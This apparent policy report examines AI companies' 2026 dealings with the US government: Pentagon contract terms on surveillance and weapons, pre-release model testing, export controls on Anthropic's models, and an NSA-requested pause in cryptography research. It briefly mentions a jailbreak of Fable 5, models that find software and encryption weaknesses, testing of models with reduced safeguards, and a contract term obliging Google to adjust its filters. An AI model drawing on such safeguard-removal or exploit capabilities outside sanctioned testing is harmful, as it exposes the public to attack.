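Bullock argued that the phrase "should not be used for" carries no legal weight, so such a use would be unwelcome but would not breach the contract. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, said that "appropriate human oversight" does not necessarily require a person to be involved between the identification of a target and the order to fire. Both comments appear in The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*.

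Google's duty to adjust its filters is the clearest difference from what OpenAI says it agreed to. Bullock reads it as requiring Google to remove any safeguard in its model that blocks something lawful the government wants to do. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, called Google's terms "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence. But Bullock told Nolan that the public has seen a smaller portion of OpenAI's contract than of Google's, and that the unseen parts may undermine OpenAI's assurances.

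In two public statements, Google neither disputed the reported terms nor claimed that it could stop a use it opposed. A spokeswoman said the company remained committed to a "private and public sector consensus" against using AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight (Urwin, *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon*, 2026). Google told Reuters that providing access to its commercial models under industry-standard terms was "a responsible approach to supporting national security" (quoted in Engadget, *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*, 2026).

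### xAI and the other suppliers

Less is known about xAI's contract than about the other two, although xAI agreed before OpenAI and Google. Nolan reports that the contract allows "all lawful use", and The Next Web says the company signed "without apparent restrictions". That may be right, but xAI has not released the terms, so the contract could contain restrictions that are not public.

On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on classified networks "for lawful operational use". The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Reflection, a startup that had not yet publicly released a model. The announcement does not mention surveillance or autonomous weapons. Nolan and Urwin both describe the terms that Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon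 accepted as similar to those of the AI developers, but neither quotes from the three companies' agreements.

The announcement raised the possibility that the Pentagon had changed the earlier contracts. In July, Warren asked Hegseth whether all eight companies had the same terms and whether OpenAI's contract still used the February 28 language. She also asked whether the Pentagon had offered any of them narrower terms that it had denied to Anthropic. She complained that the department had told Congress almost nothing beyond the phrase "lawful operational use".

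The companies' military work expanded over the summer. On August 31 the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, its platform for unclassified work, where Google's Gemini was already available (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). The papers The Intercept obtained show that amendments had added new products and services to the companies' original 2025 agreements, but the government redacted the descriptions. OpenAI told The Intercept in September that its signed agreement still reflected all three red lines.

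### An example: profiles from purchased location data

An example makes the differences between these texts easier to see. Suppose a Pentagon office outside the intelligence agencies buys a year of phone location records for a million Americans. An analyst asks a model to work out where each person lives, works and worships and which political meetings they attend, and to write a profile of each.

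The purchase is realistic, because US Special Operations Command has bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. Laperruque calculated that if only 1% of those users were American, the data would cover nearly a million Americans. Legal experts told Nolan that the government can lawfully buy such data and feed it to AI, but the law is not fully settled. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that electronic location tracking required a warrant, and Laperruque notes that no independent court has decided whether buying the data avoids that requirement. The Pentagon would probably still treat the analyst's request as lawful.

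| Text | Would it forbid the profiles? | Who might notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's restriction | Yes, as Anthropic understood it | Pentagon staff or a contractor, but not Anthropic |
| OpenAI, February 28 | Probably not, if the office had a foreign intelligence purpose | OpenAI, if its monitoring works as it says |
| OpenAI, March 2 | Yes on an ordinary reading, though the Pentagon could dispute it | OpenAI, on the same condition |
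| Google, April 27 | No, it only discourages them | Pentagon staff, and probably not Google |

Anthropic has not published the exact wording of its ban on mass surveillance, but it evidently meant the ban to cover this case. Late in the negotiations, according to thezvi, the company offered to allow some work under FISA, as long as Claude did not have to analyze large amounts of third-party and public data on Americans. Since Anthropic could not read the prompts, it would have learned of the profiles only if someone at the Pentagon or Palantir had reported them.

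Under OpenAI's first text, if the office was carrying out "intelligence activities", it would need a foreign intelligence purpose, such as finding people who had met a foreign agent. The ban on "unconstrained monitoring" adds little, because the office could cite almost any limit, such as using only a single year of data, as a constraint. If the work was not an intelligence activity, the office would mainly have to show that it was lawful. OpenAI's classifiers might flag the request, but the company would have trouble explaining which term the request broke.

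The amended text gives OpenAI a much better argument, because the analyst has deliberately chosen Americans and is using purchased data to follow their movements. But Carson imagined how an "evil" Pentagon general counsel might get around the clause. FISA treats surveillance as the interception of communications, so the lawyer could say that analyzing records the government already owns is not surveillance. "Tracking" and "monitoring" suggest something that continues over time, so a single question about who visited a mosque in Tulsa and then booked a trip to New York might not count as either.

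Laperruque found another gap in the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". If the office had bought the data to look for foreigners, it could describe the Americans in it as incidental. These arguments are fairly convincing for one search of a database but much less so for a million profiles of Americans, since it is hard to reconstruct a year of somebody's movements without tracking them.

If Bullock is right about "should not", the profiles would not breach Google's contract. It is also unclear whether "without appropriate human oversight and control" applies to surveillance as well as to weapons. If it does, having an analyst review the profiles might be enough. If Gemini refused the request, the Pentagon could ask Google to adjust the filter.

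That request might be the only sign Google received. Classified networks are cut off from the public internet, and Google cannot see the queries or answers on them, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal*. Google has said some of the access runs on its own infrastructure, which might let it see more, but it has not claimed to monitor what the Pentagon asks.

### The Google staff letter

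Google's employees had raised this problem before the company signed. On April 27 more than 600 of them sent Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, a letter asking him to refuse classified military work. The signers included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). About a third asked to remain anonymous for fear of retaliation.

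The Google employees who signed the letter wrote that AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes", according to SiliconANGLE's *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter* (2026). They argued that Google could not know how the military used a model on a classified network, so rejecting all such work was "the only way to guarantee" that the company would not become associated with the harm. Anthropic had never rejected all classified military work.

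Google signed the contract the same day. On Tuesday Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google's parent company, Alphabet, answered the critics in a memo. He wrote that "staying engaged with governments, including on national security" would help democracies benefit from responsible technologies, according to *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations*. His argument addresses the demand to leave classified work altogether, but not why Google accepted a contract without enforceable limits. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the company's memo on military partnerships did not explicitly acknowledge the agreement.

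The letter gathered about a thousand signatures, compared with more than 4,000 for the 2018 letter against Project Maven. This was partly because technology workers were in a weaker position and Google had closed the internal forums they had used to organize. Many employees also did not know about the deal. The DeepMind researcher said that Google had never clearly told staff it was negotiating the contract, or that it had signed. Employees had also seen that they could lose their jobs for protesting. Urwin notes that Google fired 50 people in April 2024 after protests over its ties to the Israeli government.

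The timing was also worse. In 2018 the staff opposed a contract that was due to expire, so Google could give way by not renewing it. In 2026 Google would have had to abandon a negotiation at the last moment or break a contract it had just signed.

But the most important difference was probably the risk of government punishment. In 2018 Google could leave Maven without being punished. By April 2026 the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing the same kind of term, and Google could argue that refusing would bring serious legal and business risks and that OpenAI and xAI had already agreed. More than 900 Google employees had publicly urged the company to support Anthropic's restrictions earlier in the year, but the exclusion gave its managers a strong reason not to.

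A director resigned in June over the Pentagon contracts and accused management of having lost its moral compass (Collins, 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). In October, the departures of two DeepMind researchers drew further attention to the military agreements. *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a BBC report that other staff had left or were preparing to leave.

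### The drone swarm contest

Google did turn down one military project in 2026, a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice control for swarms of autonomous drones. The technology would turn a commander's spoken order, such as "left", into digital instructions for the whole swarm. Google's proposal was among those selected, but the company told the government on February 11 that it was withdrawing.

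The decision followed an internal ethics review, according to records described in Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). Google blamed a lack of "resourcing", and a spokesperson said it wanted to focus on projects "where our models are most effective". Both explanations could be true, but a company that wants more military business has a reason to cite resources rather than ethics.

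The withdrawal came more than two months before the staff letter, so the letter did not cause it. The withdrawal suggests that Google's internal review can still stop a project whose military purpose is clear from the start. The classified contract gives reviewers much less to review, because Google approves access to a general-purpose model once and the Pentagon chooses the uses afterward. An officer could ask Gemini to help plan a drone attack without Google's reviewers ever considering that use.

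Google withdrew from the drone project, but xAI, Palantir and OpenAI had also advanced beyond the first round, according to BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*. Anthropic had submitted a proposal too, while it was negotiating with the Pentagon over the company's ban on lethal autonomous warfare, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg for *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). Anthropic was therefore willing to compete for the project, even though it refused the Pentagon contract terms that Google accepted after withdrawing.

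## Government access to the most capable models and discoveries

The contracts in the Pentagon dispute covered what officials could do with models that companies were already selling. AI companies also have unreleased models, and discoveries made with them, that they do not sell to everyone. An agency that wants one of these needs the company to hand it over as well as permit its use, and the company may first have to tell the agency that it exists.

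### Mythos and the agencies that wanted it

Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities without human help, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*. A bank can use this skill to repair its systems, but a criminal or spy can use it to break into them. Mondaq's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* reports that Anthropic first gave access to roughly 50 organizations, then widened it to about 200 on June 2. OpenAI also announced a system for this kind of work, GPT-5.5-Cyber. The administration had mostly tried to remove rules on AI until then, and Mondaq attributes its change of approach to the two models.

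The Pentagon excluded Anthropic as a security risk throughout this period, but other officials wanted to work with the company. In August the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government was discussing collaboration on Mythos "in an array of sensitive contexts", which the judge took as a sign that nobody seriously feared sabotage. Such collaboration was possible because the exclusion applied only to Pentagon work. President Trump had also ordered civilian agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, but the court blocked that order in March, before Anthropic introduced Mythos.

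### The executive order on early access

Government testing of unreleased models began with agreements between companies and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department. OpenAI and Anthropic already had such agreements when Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch* reports that evaluators receive models before release, including versions with reduced safeguards, and can test them in classified settings. Testers have a good reason to want reduced safeguards, since they may otherwise measure the filters instead of the model's abilities, but this access also means that officials can have a more capable version than any customer will get.

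On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gave the intelligence agencies a larger role. It directs several departments to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

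Because the NSA belongs to the Pentagon, the order made Hegseth's department partly responsible for reviewing the models of a company it had excluded.

The companies had some influence on the terms. An earlier draft, which Trump rejected in May, allowed 90 days of access, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final order describes the framework as voluntary and provides that nothing in the section on model releases authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

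That sentence only prevents officials from using this order as the basis for a licensing system. The order leaves agencies' other legal powers intact, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

### Export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about its newest models, Mythos 5 and the consumer version, Fable 5. The letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving access to any foreign national, even one living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut down both models for all customers.

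Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood the government's concern to be a "jailbreak", a way of getting around the model's safeguards. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It said that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities without a jailbreak, and that if officials applied this standard for a recall to every developer, nearly all new releases would stop.

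Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that, according to administration officials, Amazon had raised the jailbreaking problem and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cited a person familiar with the matter who said the limits also stemmed from a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic's statement answered the first concern fairly well but did not address the second, which would be a much better reason for an export control.

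The legal authority for the order came from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department privately "inform" a single company that it needs a license. The department has often done this with companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes the method as familiar but the order's breadth as unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national in the world. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, the provision Lutnick cited is for interim controls on "emerging and foundational technologies". No other agency formally reviewed the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the law did not require such a review (S&P Global,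 2026).

On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to organizations on a government list, which he reserved the right to change "at any time". Four days later he withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with new filters that blocked more cybersecurity tasks, and conceded that some ordinary coding requests would go to an older model for a while. It also promised the government access to future models before release, information about jailbreaks and misuse, and resources for joint research. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

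Anthropic had worked with the government to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, so the promise of early access was not entirely new. But Anthropic made this promise just as officials were lifting an order that had taken its best models off the market. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, although the president's order did not authorize an approval requirement.

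Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that Congress had written into law and that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It objected that a private letter without reasons met none of these conditions.

### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

In late June, two White House offices asked, but did not order, OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 while the administration built its testing framework. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

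OpenAI agreed to begin with about 20 partners. Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). Executives could not explain how officials made these decisions. WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reported that the company sent the government a list and got feedback on it.

Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's, though Altman also said it was "not our preferred long term model". When the limits ended in early July, a White House official denied that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", saying the company had never needed one (Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026)). The official may well be right about the law, but OpenAI had just seen the Commerce Department shut down a competitor's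 models, so it had good reason to treat the request as more than advice.

### The NSA's request to pause cryptography research

In the second case, the companies had made discoveries. The encryption of bank transfers, messages and passwords relies on mathematical problems that are very hard to solve. Anyone who finds a shortcut for one of these problems may be able to read private data or forge digital signatures. New "post-quantum" standards use different mathematics, chosen to withstand future quantum computers.

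Anthropic published some of its findings. In July it described an attack by Mythos Preview that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and another on a shortened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), on November 30 Anthropic published a theoretical attack on certain post-quantum schemes, which independent cryptographers said was not practical.

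The companies kept other findings private. On December 3, The New York Times reported that some weeks earlier the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. Faisal (2026) noted in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed the request at the time.

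VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, gave a similar account that included Google. He wrote that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. VandeHei did not know whether every company had paused. Reuters then reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that all three had. Anthropic's work had been in a "holding pattern" since October, and Google's had nearly stopped in November (Faisal (2026), in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*).

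The government's first public warnings were confusing. On December 2, the NSA called the companies' discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies found no "immediate and widespread threat". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both could be true if exploiting the weaknesses would take much more work or computing power, which fits VandeHei's account.

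In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the federal post-quantum standards. They said they had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They had also restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

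The companies did not announce a pause or mention the NSA's request. They defended testing their models' cryptographic abilities before release, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. If the Reuters report is right, they were publicly defending research they had largely stopped. Or they may have stopped looking for new attacks while continuing routine tests.

### Goldwasser's case against slowing research

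To support their position, the companies cited Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports coordination between AI companies, security agencies and researchers. It describes responsible disclosure as essential when a discovery threatens systems in use, especially if engineers need time to fix them. But Goldwasser distinguishes caution about publishing discoveries from slowing the research that produces them. People trust a cipher because many experts have tried and failed to break it, so less research would give them less reason to trust it. She also argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few AI companies.

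Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has an interest in the subject, but her argument depends instead on how soon others would make the same discoveries. Two companies found weaknesses independently within months of each other, which suggests that a third could too. The officials' fear of theft supports the opposite policy, because China cannot steal a method that nobody has worked out. If foreign researchers are years behind, a pause gives everyone time to switch to the new standards, but if they are close, it mainly delays the defenders.

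### What the executive can compel

The administration has obtained most of this cooperation without using a law that requires it.

| What officials want | Power to compel it | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access and testing before release | No clear power; the Defense Production Act is a possible but untested route | Companies agreed |
| Limits on who can use a model | Export controls, for access by foreign nationals | Commerce ordered Anthropic to comply; OpenAI agreed on request |
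| A pause in research | None that officials have publicly cited | The NSA asked, and three companies reportedly paused |
| Secrecy about a company's own discovery | Very limited | Companies consulted officials and withheld their methods |

The Defense Production Act might help officials get information. In 2023 President Biden used it to order developers to report their safety test results, but Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Hegseth's threat to use the Act against Anthropic concerned a model the company already supplied. Using it to obtain an unreleased model would raise many of the same legal questions.

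Secrecy is harder for the government to impose. The "born secret" rule applies only to nuclear information. Under the general rules, officials can classify information only if the government owns, produces or controls it, which would not normally include a proof found by a company's model running on the company's own computers. The government can also order secrecy for an invention described in a patent application, but a company that wants to keep a method private does not have to apply for one. Export controls might cover sharing an unpublished method with foreign researchers, although nobody has reported that the Commerce Department has tried to use them this way.

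According to the Reuters report, the NSA is considering firmer rules that would require people doing sensitive code-breaking work in the AI industry to hold security clearances. The rules would also limit commercial users' ability to find weaknesses in encryption and give the agency a first look at significant findings. Clearance holders sign agreements not to reveal classified information, so the requirement could give the government power over private researchers that it currently lacks.

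The government can use companies' voluntary commitments to put pressure on them. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). When the encryption findings became public, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said it was critical that the companies act responsibly "as they committed" in the accord.

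### Control of knowledge and control of permission

The Pentagon could have broken Anthropic's contract restrictions unnoticed because it already had the model. An agency without access to Mythos cannot get the model's abilities by ignoring a contract. It has to obtain the model, build a comparable one, or find another company that has one. Export controls do not solve this problem because they can restrict other people's access to a model without giving the government any.

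A company has even more control over a discovery, since officials may not know it exists. The NSA learned of these encryption weaknesses because the companies reported them. But a company loses most of this control once it reports the discovery. Suppose a company finds a fast way to break a cipher that American and foreign banks use, and tells the NSA so that the American banks can replace it. The NSA could use the method to read foreign messages it had recorded years earlier. The company could not withdraw the knowledge the way it could suspend access to a model or update a filter. It could ask for a promise about use before explaining the method, but it would have little chance of checking whether the agency kept it.

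A company also has less to bargain with when a competitor knows the same thing. If OpenAI had refused to tell the government about its findings, officials would still have heard about Anthropic's.

### Abilities that Congress and the public cannot see

Much of this cooperation is secret. The June order classifies the NSA's tests and provides for sharing results with developers only "as appropriate". The law firm Wilson Sonsini warned that companies would therefore have little ability to challenge a decision that their model is covered. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the administration finished the voluntary framework by its August 1 deadline but has kept it from the public. According to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), only selected companies know the details.

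VandeHei reported in December that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime". He did not name any of the models, so outsiders cannot judge whether the decisions were reasonable.

Testing can also give an agency new abilities. Officials who receive a model like Mythos with reduced safeguards have a powerful hacking tool for as long as they keep it. The June order calls for "use" requirements to protect the developer's model but does not specify them. There is no public evidence that an agency has used a test model for its own operations or that the NSA has exploited the encryption weaknesses, though the public would probably not find out if either happened.

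Congress has limited means of learning about the reviews. Its intelligence committees can question the NSA in closed session, but the order doesn't require any reports to Congress on the reviews. The Atomic Energy Commission, by contrast, had to keep a joint committee of Congress fully informed.

Outside scrutiny therefore depends largely on whether companies are willing to speak. The Commerce Department does not normally publish letters like the one it sent to Anthropic. Because Anthropic announced the order the same day, House members were able to write to Lutnick on June 18 to question this new use of export controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). In the cryptography case, the companies and the administration kept their discussions secret for months, and the companies still have not named the affected algorithms.

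They have a strong reason for this, because a name would tell attackers where to look. VandeHei thought the cooperation seemed like "smart, proactive thinking". The Rupture Brief, by contrast, warned that knowledge of where encryption fails was becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult. Guaranteeing the NSA a first look would increase that risk, because an agency that breaks codes could learn of a weakness before many of the people who need to fix it.

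## Money, infrastructure and personnel that tie companies to the administration

Contracts, construction projects and appointments also connect AI companies to the administration. These ties can give agencies new abilities, give the president political support, or make a company reluctant to object to government actions. Not every tie has all three effects. Anthropic gave the military what officials considered its best model and still refused the Pentagon's terms. An executive who praises the president at a White House event may give him political support without giving any agency new abilities.

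### The Pentagon awards of July 2025

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The companies were to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself, for combat, intelligence and office work. According to CDAO (2025), the awards would also help the companies understand what national security agencies need. That knowledge is useful to companies that hope to sell more to those agencies.

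The sums are small relative to most of the companies' revenues. If the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million on each company in a single year, that would have equaled about 1.4% of Anthropic's annualized revenue, which the company put at $14 billion in February 2026, and about 1% of the $20 billion annualized revenue that OpenAI reported for the end of 2025. It would have been about 0.05% of the revenue of Google's parent, Alphabet, which took in more than $400 billion in 2025. The money would have been significant only for xAI, which had revenue of roughly $100 million a quarter in late 2025 and has since become part of the far larger SpaceX.

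The awards therefore gave the Pentagon little leverage over most of these companies. Its power over their other customers matters far more. The revenue that Anthropic feared losing in 2026 was at least ten times the ceiling of its Pentagon contract.

A small project can also grow into a large one, as Project Maven did after Google left it. A company might keep quiet to protect its chance of a larger contract, even if it could easily do without its current one. Anthropic has lost its award, while the other three companies have extended their work to classified networks.

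### Nominal prices for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates government-wide prices through a program called OneGov. In August 2025 OpenAI offered federal agencies a year of ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency. OpenAI's *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025) presented the offer as a way to help the Trump administration meet its goals. The previous price was $191 per user, according to a GSA spokesperson in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. Other developers made similar offers, and most of the deals have since changed or run longer than planned.

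| Company | Promotional price | Terms in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency | 50% off usage charges for 27 months from October 1, 2026 |
| Anthropic | $1 per user | 40% off usage charges |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | Same price, extended to February 28, 2027 |
| xAI | $0.42 per agency | Same price, valid until March 2027 |

GSA (2025) announced the xAI deal as the cheapest and longest of these deals. The newer terms come from GSA's announcement of its second OpenAI deal, from Wilkinson's (2026) *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, and from Will's (2026) *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*.

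At these prices, the companies were paying for access to the government rather than earning money from it. Agencies gained a great deal of capability. GSA says that about 3.5 million federal employees have access to AI tools through OneGov and that agencies have saved about $1.4 billion on AI, though the actual savings depend on how much they would have bought at full price.

Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, expects bargaining power to shift from agencies to the companies. Once employees build their work around a tool, an agency that wants to switch must undo months of habit as well as pay for a new license. Federal purchasing rules already warn against suppliers that bid below cost to win a contract. "The leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal," she wrote in a paper quoted by FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*.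 She advised agencies to secure good terms while they could still walk away.

The renewals so far only partly support Tillipman's concern about dependence. OpenAI and Anthropic replaced nominal prices with charges that rise with use, which Wilkinson notes can be hard to predict. But neither deal requires a minimum purchase, so an agency can cut back at any time. The Center for Procurement Advocacy, an industry group, warned that higher costs could reduce federal AI use, according to Washington Technology's *Industry offers government a playbook for handling OneGov expirations* (2026). If agencies can respond to a price rise by using less AI, they are less dependent than Tillipman fears.

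The Department of Health and Human Services gave Claude to all its workers in December 2025. After President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, the department announced that it would disable Claude, and on March 2 it told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. By October it was planning to give Anthropic a contract without competitive bidding, according to *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (Alder, 2026).

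The department evidently valued Claude enough to return to it. But its need for Claude had not protected Anthropic in February, when one social media post from the president started the removal. Anthropic therefore has leverage over an agency when they negotiate price, but much less when the president intervenes.

### Stargate

Stargate, a venture to build data centers for OpenAI, gave President Trump a large investment plan to promote on his first full day in office. On January 21, 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment group SoftBank and Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle joined him at the White House for the announcement. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) said the venture intended to invest $500 billion over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. Trump told the audience that it would create more than 100,000 jobs "almost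 immediately", according to Just Security.

The money was private, but Trump got much of the credit at the announcement. Son told him, "We wouldn't have decided to do this unless you won." That was at best partly true, because builders had evidently started work before Trump took office. According to Maginative's *SoftBank, OpenAI, and Oracle Launch $500 Billion AI Infrastructure Initiative*, Ellison said at the same event that ten buildings were already under construction in Abilene, Texas. In return, Trump offered to use emergency declarations to help the project get electricity, Fierce Sensors reported.

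The project has since expanded beyond Abilene. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that the New Mexico site, which is under construction, will have the computing power of about 5.1 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2028.

The federal government is most deeply involved in Ohio, where SB Energy, a SoftBank company, is building a campus in Pike County. OpenAI signed a 20-year lease on the campus in August 2026. SB Energy rents part of the land from the federal government. That part belongs to a former uranium enrichment plant that the government built to supply its own nuclear program. The plant is one of 16 federal sites that the Energy Department had identified for possible data centers, according to CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants*.

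The administration also helped find the money for the power supply. Japan had agreed to invest in American projects in return for lower tariffs, and the Department of Energy (2026) said that agreement provides $33.3 billion for gas-fired generation at the site. In exchange for the land, SB Energy promised to pay for faster cleanup of the old plant. It also agreed to pay for new transmission lines, which helps Trump answer the complaint that data centers raise household electricity bills. OpenAI (2026) publicly thanked the administration for its "leadership" in redeveloping the site.

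The 10-gigawatt data center campus that OpenAI is leasing from SB Energy gives the executive more to withhold than the $200 million Pentagon award did. OpenAI said that the campus depends on permits, environmental reviews, financing and new power plants. It will pay rent only for capacity that SB Energy has completed, so a delay would leave it short of computing power before it lost money. Nvidia bears much of the financial risk. Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* that Nvidia could have to cover up to $105 billion if OpenAI abandons the lease and SB Energy has to sell the site at a loss.

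Obstructing the project would hurt the executive too. OpenAI expects it to create 35,000 construction jobs, and officials have presented it as a success of the president's trade policy. The first 800 megawatts will not be available until 2028, and construction will continue until 2032, long after Trump's term ends in January 2029. OpenAI therefore has reason to stay on good terms with the next administration too, whichever party wins.

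Elsewhere, OpenAI's plans depend less on Washington. In November 2026, Texas approved a 620-engine gas plant for Stargate Frontier, a campus that Vantage Data Centers is building for OpenAI. The state had just resumed issuing permits after a two-month pause. According to *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* (Thomas, 2026), Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had promised during her campaign to pause all data center permits until new rules were in place. A friendly president could speed up federal reviews for such a campus but could not simply issue the state's permit.

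### The Genesis Mission

Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The Energy Department runs the program, which aims to speed up scientific research by combining AI models with the national laboratories' supercomputers and data. Twenty-four organizations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, signed agreements in December to take part.

The laboratories get better models, and the companies get to work with leading scientists on hard problems, perhaps using data that nobody can buy. Much of that data comes from decades of government experiments, so the companies can't get it elsewhere, which gives the department bargaining power. The companies have less bargaining power because several of them offer similar models.

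After the president's order in February 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that looks after nuclear weapons, told its teams to "pause work" that used Anthropic's models and issued stop-work orders to the company, even though Anthropic had an agreement with the department. By October, Anthropic's relationship with officials outside the Pentagon appeared solid, according to Wilkinson. In the meantime, a court had issued an order and several agencies had come to want Mythos.

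### Executives in the Army Reserve

In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its Reserve. They were Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, who was by then advising the startup Thinking Machines Lab; Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer; and Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer. They joined a new unit, Detachment 201, to advise the Army part-time on technology.

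The Army gained expert advice it would have struggled to hire, and the companies gained contacts and an early understanding of what the Army might buy. This creates an obvious conflict of interest. But there is little sign that companies needed someone in the unit to win business. When the Pentagon announced its four awards a month later, OpenAI received the same ceiling as Anthropic, Google and xAI, none of which had anyone in the unit.

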